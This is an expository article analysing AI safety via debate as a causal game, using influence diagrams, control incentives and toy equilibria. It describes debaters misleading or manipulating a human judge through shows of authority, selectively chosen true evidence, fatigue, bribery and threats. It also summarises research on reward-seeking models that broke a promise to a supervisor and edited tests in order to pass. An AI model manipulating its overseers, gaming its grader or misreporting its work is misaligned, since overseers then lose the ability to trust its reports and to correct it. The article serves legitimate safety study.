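# AI safety via debate as a causal game with a human judge

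## What AI debate and causal game models are

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and argue for their answers in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The debater the judge picks receives the reward. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI.

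A causal game is a diagram that shows who makes each decision, what information they have, and how the decision affects each party's payoff. Its arrows represent cause and effect, so an analyst can also work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system. Debate suits this kind of diagram because it consists of decisions, a verdict and rewards. The diagram helps show when a debater gains more by arguing honestly than by misleading the judge, which the debate proposal leaves open.

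### Answers that people cannot check

Most methods for getting an AI system to do what people want depend on a person recognising good work. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much they demand of that person. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system can copy them. People can't perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can easily grade them. For still harder tasks, the system's answers may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticisms might be flawed too.

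Some plans take too long to judge by their results. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a plan for keeping the climate healthy for the next hundred years. Following the plan to see how it turns out would be far too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime.

Newer examples are closer to how AI is used now. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, some of which could be bad, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished output very hard to judge directly.

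Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call work of this kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. Training on human approval does not solve the problem, because it concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues consider debate a possible remedy but doubt that existing versions are enough, because none has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

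### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters, call them Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

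The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, because the reward depends only on the verdict. The debate is mainly for training. Afterward, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge hears only the single line of argument that the debaters chose to pursue, not every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches to a new answer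 partway through, such as Hawaii, has conceded that the original answer could not be defended and should lose.

Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, neither debater has to defend a side. Both may give the same answer, and neither has the job of fooling the judge. Later work often assigns fixed roles. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a Proposer defends an answer and a Responder must argue for the opposite one.

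Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The intuition is that a lie has to be consistent with everything around it. In one of their examples, only the debaters can see a photograph of a cat. Alice points to a small rectangle in it and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed the picture shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation.

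Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training can find this strategy. They offer a small experiment with images of digits and an analogy from complexity theory in support, but treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

They also list ways debate could fail. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false opening statement may survive any rebuttal if the judge is inclined to believe it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that people may not be smart enough to judge well even after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to its simplest facts. Lechner and colleagues point out that most theoretical work analyses the finished game, in which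 the debaters already know how the judge behaves. Even if that game has a winning honest strategy, a learning system may not find it during training.

### One agent's decision as a causal graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of variables joined by arrows, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its payoffs. In an example adapted from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), with invented numbers, a recommendation system shows a user either a political or an apolitical post, and its reward is the user's click.

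The diagram has four nodes. Two are chance nodes, which represent facts the agent does not choose: whether the user follows politics, and whether the user's opinions end up polarised. The choice of post is a decision node. The click is a utility node, which represents the quantity whose expected value the agent maximises. A utility node has no outgoing arrows. Chance nodes are usually drawn as circles or ovals, decision nodes as squares or rectangles, and utility nodes as diamonds.

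Arrows into chance and utility nodes are causal. The post affects the user's opinions, and the click depends on the post, the opinions and the user's interest in politics. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. Here one information link runs from the user's interest to the choice of post. The resulting opinions have no link to that choice because they do not yet exist when the system makes it.

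A policy is a rule that assigns a choice, or a probability for each choice, to everything the agent might observe. Suppose half of all users follow politics. They click on political posts with probability 0.6 and on apolitical ones with probability 0.3, while everyone else clicks with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. The best policy matches the post to the user and averages 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 clicks per post. Without the information link, the system would have to treat all users alike and could average only 0.40.

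Once a policy is fixed, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model that can be used to predict the effect of an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In this example, political posts polarise half of the people who see them, and apolitical posts polarise nobody. Among users who follow politics, the polarised ones click on political posts with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4, which averages to the 0.6 above. If an intervention keeps everyone "not polarised" while the policy stays the same, the click rate falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so part of the system's reward came from changed opinions.

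Among users who happen to be unpolarised, the figure would instead be about 0.47, because people with no interest in politics are overrepresented in that group. The arrows have to be causal because correlations alone would not distinguish the two quantities.

Treating a trained system as an agent with a utility is an assumption. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, call the utility "a kind of fiction" because a deployed system may no longer receive any reward. The fiction is useful as long as the system keeps acting as if it were maximising its training reward. The assumption fits less well when the system's reasoning is limited or an unusual input disrupts its behaviour.

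### Several agents

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several agents by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. In the paper's example, Alice wants a view of the ocean and considers poisoning a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard. Bob cannot see the poisoning, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice later decides whether to build a patio, knowing whether the doctor came but unable to observe the tree's health. Information links in the diagram record what each agent knows when making each decision.

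In this example, Alice cannot find her best policy without knowing something about Bob's, because whether she benefits from poisoning the tree depends on how likely he is to call the doctor when it looks sick. Debaters are in the same position. Everitt and colleagues published a diagram of debate in this format in 2019.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of causal modelling and game theory. Their diagrams are not strictly causal, though, because the arrows between chance nodes need only get the probabilities right, and an arrow from symptom to disease can do that as well as one from disease to symptom. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) added the causal requirement. It defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal model whatever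 policies the agents adopt. A causal influence diagram is a causal game with one agent.

The effect of an intervention in a game can depend on whether the other agents know about the change in time to adapt, a complication that is mostly hidden in a single-agent model. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. The firm wants hard workers but sees only whether an applicant went to university. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one.

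If someone forces the worker to attend and the firm does not find out before fixing its hiring rule, the worker's expected payoff can be as high as 3.5 or as low as −1.5, depending on whether the rule favours graduates. If a lottery instead decides who attends, and the firm knows this when it sets its rule, the firm can no longer infer temperament from a degree. It then does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call the forced attendance a post-policy intervention and the announced lottery a pre-policy intervention.

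The distinction also applies to debate, although this is an inference from their definitions and not one of their results. Giving the judge new instructions before training is a pre-policy intervention, because the debaters will adapt their strategies to them. Replacing the judge after training is a post-policy intervention, because the debaters keep the strategies they learned with the original judge.

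Counterfactual questions are about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a judge who sided with Bob would have sided with Alice if Bob had left out his last statement. Probabilities alone cannot answer such questions, so Hammond and colleagues define a structural causal game, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a background variable that holds all the randomness. One first uses what actually happened to update beliefs about the background variables, such as how attentive the judge was, then removes Bob's last statement and recomputes the verdict.

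### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A toy debate shows both ideas. Suppose each debater has just two strategies, to argue honestly or to mislead the judge. Each entry is Alice's probability of winning, and Bob's is 1 minus that. Because the two probabilities always sum to 1, the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The numbers are again invented, and a real debater's strategy would be far more complex, since it would specify a reply for every possible course of the debate.

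| | Bob argues honestly | Bob misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues honestly** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Alice misleads** | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In line with the central claim, this judge usually recognizes misleading arguments once an honest opponent has answered them. If both debaters are honest, Alice or Bob would lower their own payoff from 0.5 to 0.3 by switching to misleading arguments. Mutual honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in the table. If both mislead, either could raise their own payoff to 0.7 by becoming honest.

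If the judge is easier to fool, an honest Alice might beat a misleading Bob only 40% of the time, and a misleading Alice might beat an honest Bob 60% of the time. Mutual honesty is then no longer an equilibrium, because either debater can raise their chance of winning from 50% to 60% by misleading. The only equilibrium is for both to mislead. The rules and the zero-sum reward are the same as before; only the judge's response to what the debaters say has changed.

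## The 2019 influence diagram of debate

In 2019, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues published influence diagrams of several proposals for safe AI, including debate. They used the same notation for each, so that readers can compare what each system optimises and what it can affect. The paper covers debate in three short paragraphs and one graph.

### Nodes and arrows

The graph starts from Q, the user's question. Each debater then makes a series of statements, written Aᵢᵏ for the i-th statement by debater k, so A₂¹ is the first debater's second statement. J is the verdict, and R¹ and R² are the debaters' rewards. The statements are decision nodes and the rewards are utility nodes. The first debater's nodes are red and the second's are green. The verdict is a chance node because the judge has neither a decision nor a utility, though other models treat the judge as a player.

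Everitt and colleagues state only one dependence in words, which is that each debater's reward depends on the verdict. The rules of the 2018 game imply the others:

| Node | Who determines it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The user | Nothing else in the graph |
| A₁¹ and A₁², the opening answers | The debaters | Q |
| Later statements | The debaters | Q and the statements so far |
| J | The judge | Q and all the statements |
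| R¹ and R² | The reward rule | J |

The 2019 description leaves unclear whether the second debater sees the first debater's opening answer before choosing its own. If the second debater does see it, the diagram has an information link from A₁¹ to A₁², and the second debater can base its answer on the first's. If they answer simultaneously, there is no such link.

Arrows drawn straight from the statements to the rewards could predict the same payoffs without J, but they would not show what happens if a verdict is overturned. A doctoral thesis by Carey (2024), *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses D, which is 0 or 1. A second variable, W, copies D, and the utility is W + D. Deleting the arrow from W and setting the utility to 2D gives the same payoff for every choice. But if someone holds W at 0 from outside, an agent that chooses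 1 gets a utility of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. The verdict in debate corresponds to W, so a graph without arrows from J to the rewards would wrongly imply that overturning a verdict leaves the rewards unchanged.

### Where the reward comes from

Debate contrasts with supervised learning, the ordinary method of training a system on labelled examples, which the same paper also diagrams. In supervised learning, the system answers a question, and its reward depends on how well the answer matches a label. The diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label, because the label was produced independently of the answer. The system can therefore increase its reward only by predicting the label better.

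Adding an arrow from the answer to the state of the world gives the diagram of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts stock prices and learns the outcome after people have traded on its predictions. The system forecasts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the forecast enough, the company goes bankrupt and the system receives its full reward for accuracy.

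Debate has no label. The reward comes from the judge's verdict, which the debaters' statements affect, so the graph has the same shape as the prophecy's, in which the system also influences what determines its reward. The difference is that the stock forecast comes true, while a debater who wins with a false answer changes the judge's mind without making the answer true. The 2019 paper does not draw this comparison, but it follows from the two graphs.

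Everitt and colleagues describe a fix for prophecies called the counterfactual oracle. This system earns the reward it would have received if nobody had read its answer, so it gains nothing by changing the world. When they invited comments online, one reader doubted the fix because it assumes that nobody can manipulate the automated scoring and that the scoring measures the right quantity. Everitt and colleagues agreed that their argument depends on those assumptions. Debate could not use this fix, because a judge who has not read the statements has no basis for a verdict. Debaters must be able to influence the judge who sets their reward, although the same kind of influence is a defect in the stock example.

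The paper makes only modest claims for debate. It describes debate as a powerful way for the user to find flaws in a proposed answer, and as a way to give rewards without waiting decades to see how a plan turns out. But it says there is "no guarantee that the winning answer is correct", and it doesn't calculate an equilibrium or prove that honest argument wins.

### What the graph leaves out

No node in the graph represents the true answer. This matters little for an arithmetic problem, because the question fixes the answer and a debater's policy can be accurate by depending on Q alone. Irving and colleagues' photograph of a cat is harder to represent. If the photograph is part of Q, the judge sees it too, but the example requires that the judge not see it. If it is not part of Q, the debaters' statements cannot depend on it. The graph would need another node for the photograph, with information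 links to the debaters' statements and no arrow to the verdict.

The diagram also omits the judge's knowledge and biases. Everitt and colleagues allow a modeller to leave out a variable by averaging over it, unless it causes other nodes to vary together. Their example is reward modelling, in which a system learns what people want from their feedback. That diagram has to include the human variable behind the feedback because this variable explains why separate pieces of feedback are correlated.

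The paper does not apply this rule to debate, but under it, a graph of one debate can omit the judge's biases if they affect only the verdict. If the same judge decides a thousand debates and always favours confident speakers, however, that bias is a common cause of all thousand verdicts, and a graph of the whole training process needs a node for it. A graph also needs this node if the debaters learn of the bias beforehand, because their statements then depend on it too.

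Finally, the graph contains no numbers, so the arrows from J to R¹ and R² show that both rewards depend on the verdict, but not how. The same graph can therefore represent games with different incentives. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the game is zero-sum. If both debaters get 1 whenever the judge is satisfied, they do best by agreeing on whatever satisfies the judge, and neither has a reason to point out errors.

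### The objection that the nodes hold most of the information

Another reader of the 2019 paper objected to the diagrams in general, arguing that each node stands for a complicated function and that one usually learns far more about an AI system from the contents of the nodes than from the connections between them. Two modellers may also divide a system into nodes differently, so differences between their diagrams may be due more to the modellers than to the systems. The reader advised that if a diagram makes sense only alongside a careful written description, the description may be enough.

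The authors replied that they had split and combined nodes several times to highlight the main dynamics of each proposal. They said some diagrams are more detailed than others because the proposals themselves are. They also pointed out that causal graphs have a precise mathematical meaning, and said they had not found one for the information-flow diagrams the reader had considered as an alternative.

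Later work gives the objection some support. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) draws an influence diagram of an agent with a built-in safety layer and finds that the same diagram fits the baseline agent perfectly, so the graph does not show the safety layer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) applies the 2019 paper's programme to indifference methods, which aim to make an agent indifferent to events such as being switched off. Drawing these methods was much harder than expected. The 2021 paper suggests modelling some proposals with two diagrams to show the role of the agent's machine learning more explicitly.

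The objection is largely right for debate. The two judges in the toy game above have identical graphs but opposite equilibria, and they differ only in the function inside J. The graph still helps locate the problem in J and work out which further variables a fuller model would need.

Everitt and colleagues assume a reward-maximising agent. This assumption fits less well when reasoning is limited or inputs are unusual, and both cases matter for debate. An optimal policy includes the best reply to every argument, however long that reply would take to find, so the diagram cannot represent an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort. If an odd string of words makes an AI judge favour whoever writes it, the diagram shows only an ordinary arrow from a statement to the verdict.

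### Whether trained debaters pursue the reward

The utility nodes represent each debater's reward during training, but the trained system may have learned to pursue something else. The 2019 paper stated that deployed agents act as if they were optimising their training reward. A reader objected that the objective one would infer from a trained agent's behaviour is often different. The authors called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

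In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment that bears on the question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work. A model that writes good code because it wants to help and one that writes good code to please the grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good code. The researchers distinguished between them by changing the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

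They did this by training a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as though some claim were true. Simply putting the claim in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

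grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader wants f and users want the opposite) − (rate of style f when the preferences are swapped)

The grader's and users' preferences must conflict. In early trials the researchers described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

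The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives detailed results for four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairings, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

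A second test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run.

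Højmark and colleagues also checked that the method measures what it should. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party for all three, but on three other evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They then tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

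These results make it more reasonable to model a heavily trained debater as a reward maximiser, but they do not come from debates. The graders in the documents were automated code scorers, and most of the tasks were short. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single run, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, debaters trained on many kinds of question would fit the diagram better than debaters trained on one.

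The diagram does not strictly require debaters to seek reward. A debater that wins through good habits of argument, without ever considering what the judge rewards, also acts as if it were maximising its reward, as long as the judge stays the same. If the judge changes, this debater keeps its old habits, while a reward-seeker that learns of the new judge's preferences adapts to them, even without further training. To represent this adaptation, the graph would need a node for the judge's preferences and an information link from it to the statements. This is an inference from the experiment and from the definition of a policy, and neither source applies it to debate.

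### The limits of causal incentive models

Carey helped to develop the causal theory of incentives, and the thesis ends by assessing the theory's weaknesses. Much of the theory consists of graphical criteria, which use only the arrows to rule out particular incentives. One of these is the control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the agent's utility. Carey writes that the criteria can address only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. This is a serious limitation for debate. The graph cannot and should not rule out an incentive to influence the judge, because persuading the judge is the debaters' task. But it also cannot show whether honest or misleading statements move the verdict further, which is a question of strength.

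Measuring strength is difficult too, because some of the definitions depend on counterfactual questions, such as how the same judge would have ruled if Bob had left out a statement. Only one of the two verdicts occurs, so researchers cannot infer from data how the two are related without further assumptions. Carey suggests adding such assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test. Average effects are easier to measure, because an experimenter can randomly assign judges to read a transcript with or without the statement.

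Designers also need causal knowledge that they often lack. To stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users' preferences, they must know how the system represents the manipulation or how those preferences would develop naturally. According to Carey, most leading systems do not use explicit causal models, and any causal knowledge they have is spread across thousands or millions of internal weights. By 2024, only a handful of studies had tried to use the incentive concepts in practical experiments.

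Carey advises starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for uses. One of the thesis's examples is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. A causal model can help show whether a system would benefit from explaining itself, but not whether it is able to. Similarly, a debater defending a true answer may have a strong incentive to explain it but be unable to do so in terms the judge can follow.

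## Incentives to influence the judge, by honest argument or by manipulation

In the 2019 graph, a debater influences the verdict only through the arrows from statements to verdict, whatever the statements contain. Distinguishing honest argument from manipulation requires a graph that shows more of the judge and a definition of an incentive to influence a particular variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) gives that definition.

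### Control incentives

Take an agent that follows an optimal policy and has observed o. Leave its decision unchanged, but give one variable X the value it would have had under a different decision d. Write this value as X_d. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, such a swap changes its expected utility:

E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The recommendation system described earlier, for example, shows political posts to users who follow politics. If such a user instead had the unpolarised opinions that an apolitical post would have left, the system's expected utility would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, so the system has a control incentive on opinions. If polarisation did not affect clicks, this change in opinions would not affect expected utility. Polarisation would then be a side effect, and the system would have no control incentive on it even if every optimal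 policy caused it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. When there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the probabilities and payoffs. *MONA* (2025) applies this test to a training method that rewards an AI system for an overseer's approval of each step rather than for its later results. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained this way has one only on the current step. The overseer's approval is part of the current step, so the incentive to influence the overseer remains.

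The 2021 paper also defines a response incentive. A variable has one if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The test is to delete the information links that give the agent no useful information about its utility, then check whether a directed path remains from the variable to the decision. In debate, the obvious variable to test is the true answer.

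### Applying the test to debate

These results cover diagrams with a single decision, while a debate has two agents and many statements. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, and that earlier work reduced larger problems to a single decision by fixing the policies for the others. They do not apply their test to debate, but both methods work there too.

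If Bob's policy is fixed, his statements become chance nodes, because a known rule determines how he replies to anything Alice says. We can also replace Alice's separate decisions about what to say with a single choice, made before the debate, of a complete plan for what to say after every possible exchange. Her statements then become chance nodes too, so the only decision left is her plan, and the only utility is her reward, R¹.

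The graph now has a path from Alice's plan through her statements and the verdict J to her reward R¹, so it allows a control incentive on the verdict. Since R¹ depends only on J, replacing the verdict with the one another plan would produce has the same effect on her reward as switching to that plan. So Alice has a control incentive on the verdict whenever some other plan would change her chance of winning, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Another path runs from her statements through Bob's replies to the verdict, so she may also gain by steering Bob into a weak reply.

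We can't tell from Alice's incentive to influence the judge whether she will argue honestly or mislead. In the toy games she has this incentive with either judge, but if Bob is honest, her best plan is to be honest with the discerning judge and to mislead the one who is easier to fool.

Sometimes the payoffs don't determine whether an agent will help a person or manipulate them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation system whose user prefers either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive. The system earns 1 whenever the user watches. Matching the user's taste and always showing addictive content both earn 1 every time, so the helpful policy and the manipulative one are both optimal. If the user were immune to addictive content, only the helpful policy would be optimal.

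Fixing Bob's policy also has a drawback, because in training he would adapt to a change in Alice's. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define a related incentive for several agents at a Nash equilibrium. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable if it could have played some worse strategy under which the variable would have behaved differently, whichever best responses the other agents chose. This incentive is present in both toy games too. With the discerning judge, for example, Alice lowers her chance of winning if she switches from being honest to misleading, because Bob's best response is still to be honest.

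### Adding the evidence and the judge's state

To distinguish the ways of changing a verdict, one can split the arrow from statements to verdict into two routes. The published diagram does not do this, and the extension below is a new construction, not a result from the literature. It adds three chance nodes:

| Node | What it represents | What it depends on | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The true answer | Nothing else in the graph | E, and the debaters' statements through information links |
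| E | The evidence about the answer that the judge takes in | W and the statements | J |
| B | The judge's state, such as fatigue or trust in a speaker | The statements | J |

The arrow from W to E represents whatever the judge can check, such as a pixel in a photograph or a quoted passage. The information links assume that the debaters know the answer. If they have only clues, the links should start from the clues.

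Writing A for Alice's statements and R for her reward, there are now two paths to compare, A → E → J → R and A → B → J → R. Manipulation, in the sense used here, means changing the verdict by a path that avoids E. The graph allows a control incentive on E and on B alike. In the following invented example, each entry is Alice's probability of winning against a fixed Bob:

| | Judge in an ordinary state | Judge impressed by Alice |
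|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence for Alice** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Weak evidence for Alice** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose Alice's statement can contain either strong evidence or a show of authority, but not both. Strong evidence leaves the judge in an ordinary state and wins with probability 0.6. A show of authority gives the judge only weak evidence but wins with probability 0.7, so Alice prefers it. If she made the show of authority and the judge's state, B, stayed ordinary, she would win with probability 0.3, so she has a control incentive on B. If the show of authority affected the judge as before but the evidence the judge received, E, were strong, she would win with probability 0.9, so she also has a control incentive on E.

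The new graph also shows when the truth matters to Alice. Suppose the judge can't check anything, so there is no arrow from W to E, and Bob's policy ignores W. Knowing the true answer then doesn't help Alice predict which statements will win, so her information link from W is useless and W has no response incentive. The same is true of Bob if Alice ignores W. So if both debaters ignore the truth, neither has a reason to start using it unless the judge can check something.

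### Misleading with real evidence

A debater can use the path through E to mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to present. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and the judge initially thinks it equally likely to be effective or ineffective. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.8 if the drug is effective and 0.3 if it is ineffective. Alice, who is arguing that the drug works, reports two successful trials.

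A judge who treats these as two randomly chosen trials will conclude that the drug is effective with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88. But even if the drug were ineffective, Alice would have at least two successes in ten trials to report about 85% of the time. A judge who knows that she would report two successes whenever she could should put the probability at only about 0.54. Although everything Alice said was true, she misled the judge. This does not count as manipulation by the definition used here, because she influenced the judge through evidence about the answer.

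*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a simpler example in which a player gains by revealing information. One player is cautious and picks the move with the best worst-case payoff. The opponent reveals something that raises the worst case of the other move, so the cautious player switches and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. Disclosure does not always help the opponent, because the cautious player switches only if it changes which move has the better worst case.

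In a debate, Bob can counter selective evidence by reporting the failed trials. This works if he knows about them and has room to mention them, and if the judge understands why they matter.

### Why the opponent may not cancel manipulation

Bob gains whenever Alice loses, so he also has an incentive to counteract her influence on the judge's state, but the two influences do not necessarily cancel.

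A debater can tire the judge with long statements, but neither debater can reverse that fatigue with another statement. If fatigue moves each debater's chance of winning closer to 50%, it helps the one who was more likely to lose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly suggests that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make its outcome more variable.

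Trust may be easier to build than to undo. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. Even after the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may go on believing the convincing one. They suggest telling judges to punish a debater who has been caught misleading them, even if the resulting verdict does not answer the original question. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, so the punishment depends on the judge understanding what the opponent has exposed.

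Debaters can make the verdict less reliable even when they are equally skilled. If Alice and Bob both use their statements to appear authoritative, the judge may trust them equally and favour neither. But the judge will have seen little evidence, so the verdict will be a poor guide to which answer is true.

### Pfeffer and Gal's four reasoning patterns

So far the judge has been a chance node. An older classification of motives suggests what might change if the judge made a decision of their own. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, asked what has to be true of a diagram for an agent to care which action it takes. They found four patterns. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, turned them into an algorithm that searches the graph for the relevant paths:

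| Pattern | What the agent can do | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Affect its own utility without relying on another agent's decision | A directed path from its decision to its utility with no other decision on the way |
| Manipulation | Change what another agent stands to gain or lose | A path from its decision to the other agent's utility that avoids the other agent's decision |
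| Signalling | Convey something it knows | Something the agent knows that bears on both agents' utilities |
| Revealing or denying | Control how much another agent finds out | Something the other agent learns from, affected both by the first agent's decision and by a fact the other agent cares about |

The last three patterns also require that the agent's decision can influence the other agent's decision, which in turn affects the first agent's utility.

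Pfeffer and Gal use "manipulation" to mean influencing another agent's payoff, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this discussion. Manipulation in this sense need not be sinister. In one of Antos and Pfeffer's examples, an employer manipulates a worker by offering higher pay for good work.

If the judge is modeled as a chance node, Alice's statements affect her reward without passing through another agent's decision, so honest evidence, selective evidence and flattery all count as direct effects. None of these sources applies the patterns to debate, but if the judge is instead a player who earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the tests give the following results.

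The direct effect pattern no longer applies, because every path from Alice's statements to her reward now passes through a decision by the judge or Bob. For evidence, the revealing or denying pattern applies instead, because Alice's statements and the true answer both affect E, which the judge sees, and the judge's payoff depends on the true answer. The selective report of the drug trials and Bob's reply both fit this pattern.

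Signalling depends on whether the judge can check anything. In a card game that Antos and Pfeffer analyse, a player sees a high, medium or low card and tells a guesser what it is, truthfully or not. The guesser wins $10 for a correct guess. The speaker earns $10, $5 or $2 for a guess of high, medium or low, whatever the card is, and so has no reason to let the message depend on the card. The guesser therefore ignores the message. Adding a second informed speaker, who earns money by matching the guess, does not help. Debaters are also rewarded according to the verdict, not the truth, so debate differs from this game mainly because the judge can check some claims. The truth affects which claims will survive checking, so Alice's knowledge of W then bears on her reward.

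Manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense requires Alice to affect the judge's payoff other than through the verdict. If the judge cares only about being correct, bribery and threats qualify but flattery does not. The 2019 paper on truth-telling warns that a debater might attempt both, and that the judge need only believe the debater can carry out the promise or threat. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a similar threat, which an AI system uses to influence what another team's AI system learns to pursue. It threatens to destroy every vaccine unless the human on that team changes what they say they want, and the human does best by giving in.

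The scheme doesn't describe influence through the judge's state well, because Pfeffer and Gal's proof that the four patterns are complete assumes that no agent bases its decision on information irrelevant to its payoff. Under this assumption, the judge ignores an air of authority that has no connection with the truth, and the path through B has no effect. The assumption therefore excludes judges who are swayed by irrelevant information, the weakness that manipulation exploits. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that people may not satisfy the assumption and that their graphical test cannot measure how strong a pattern is.

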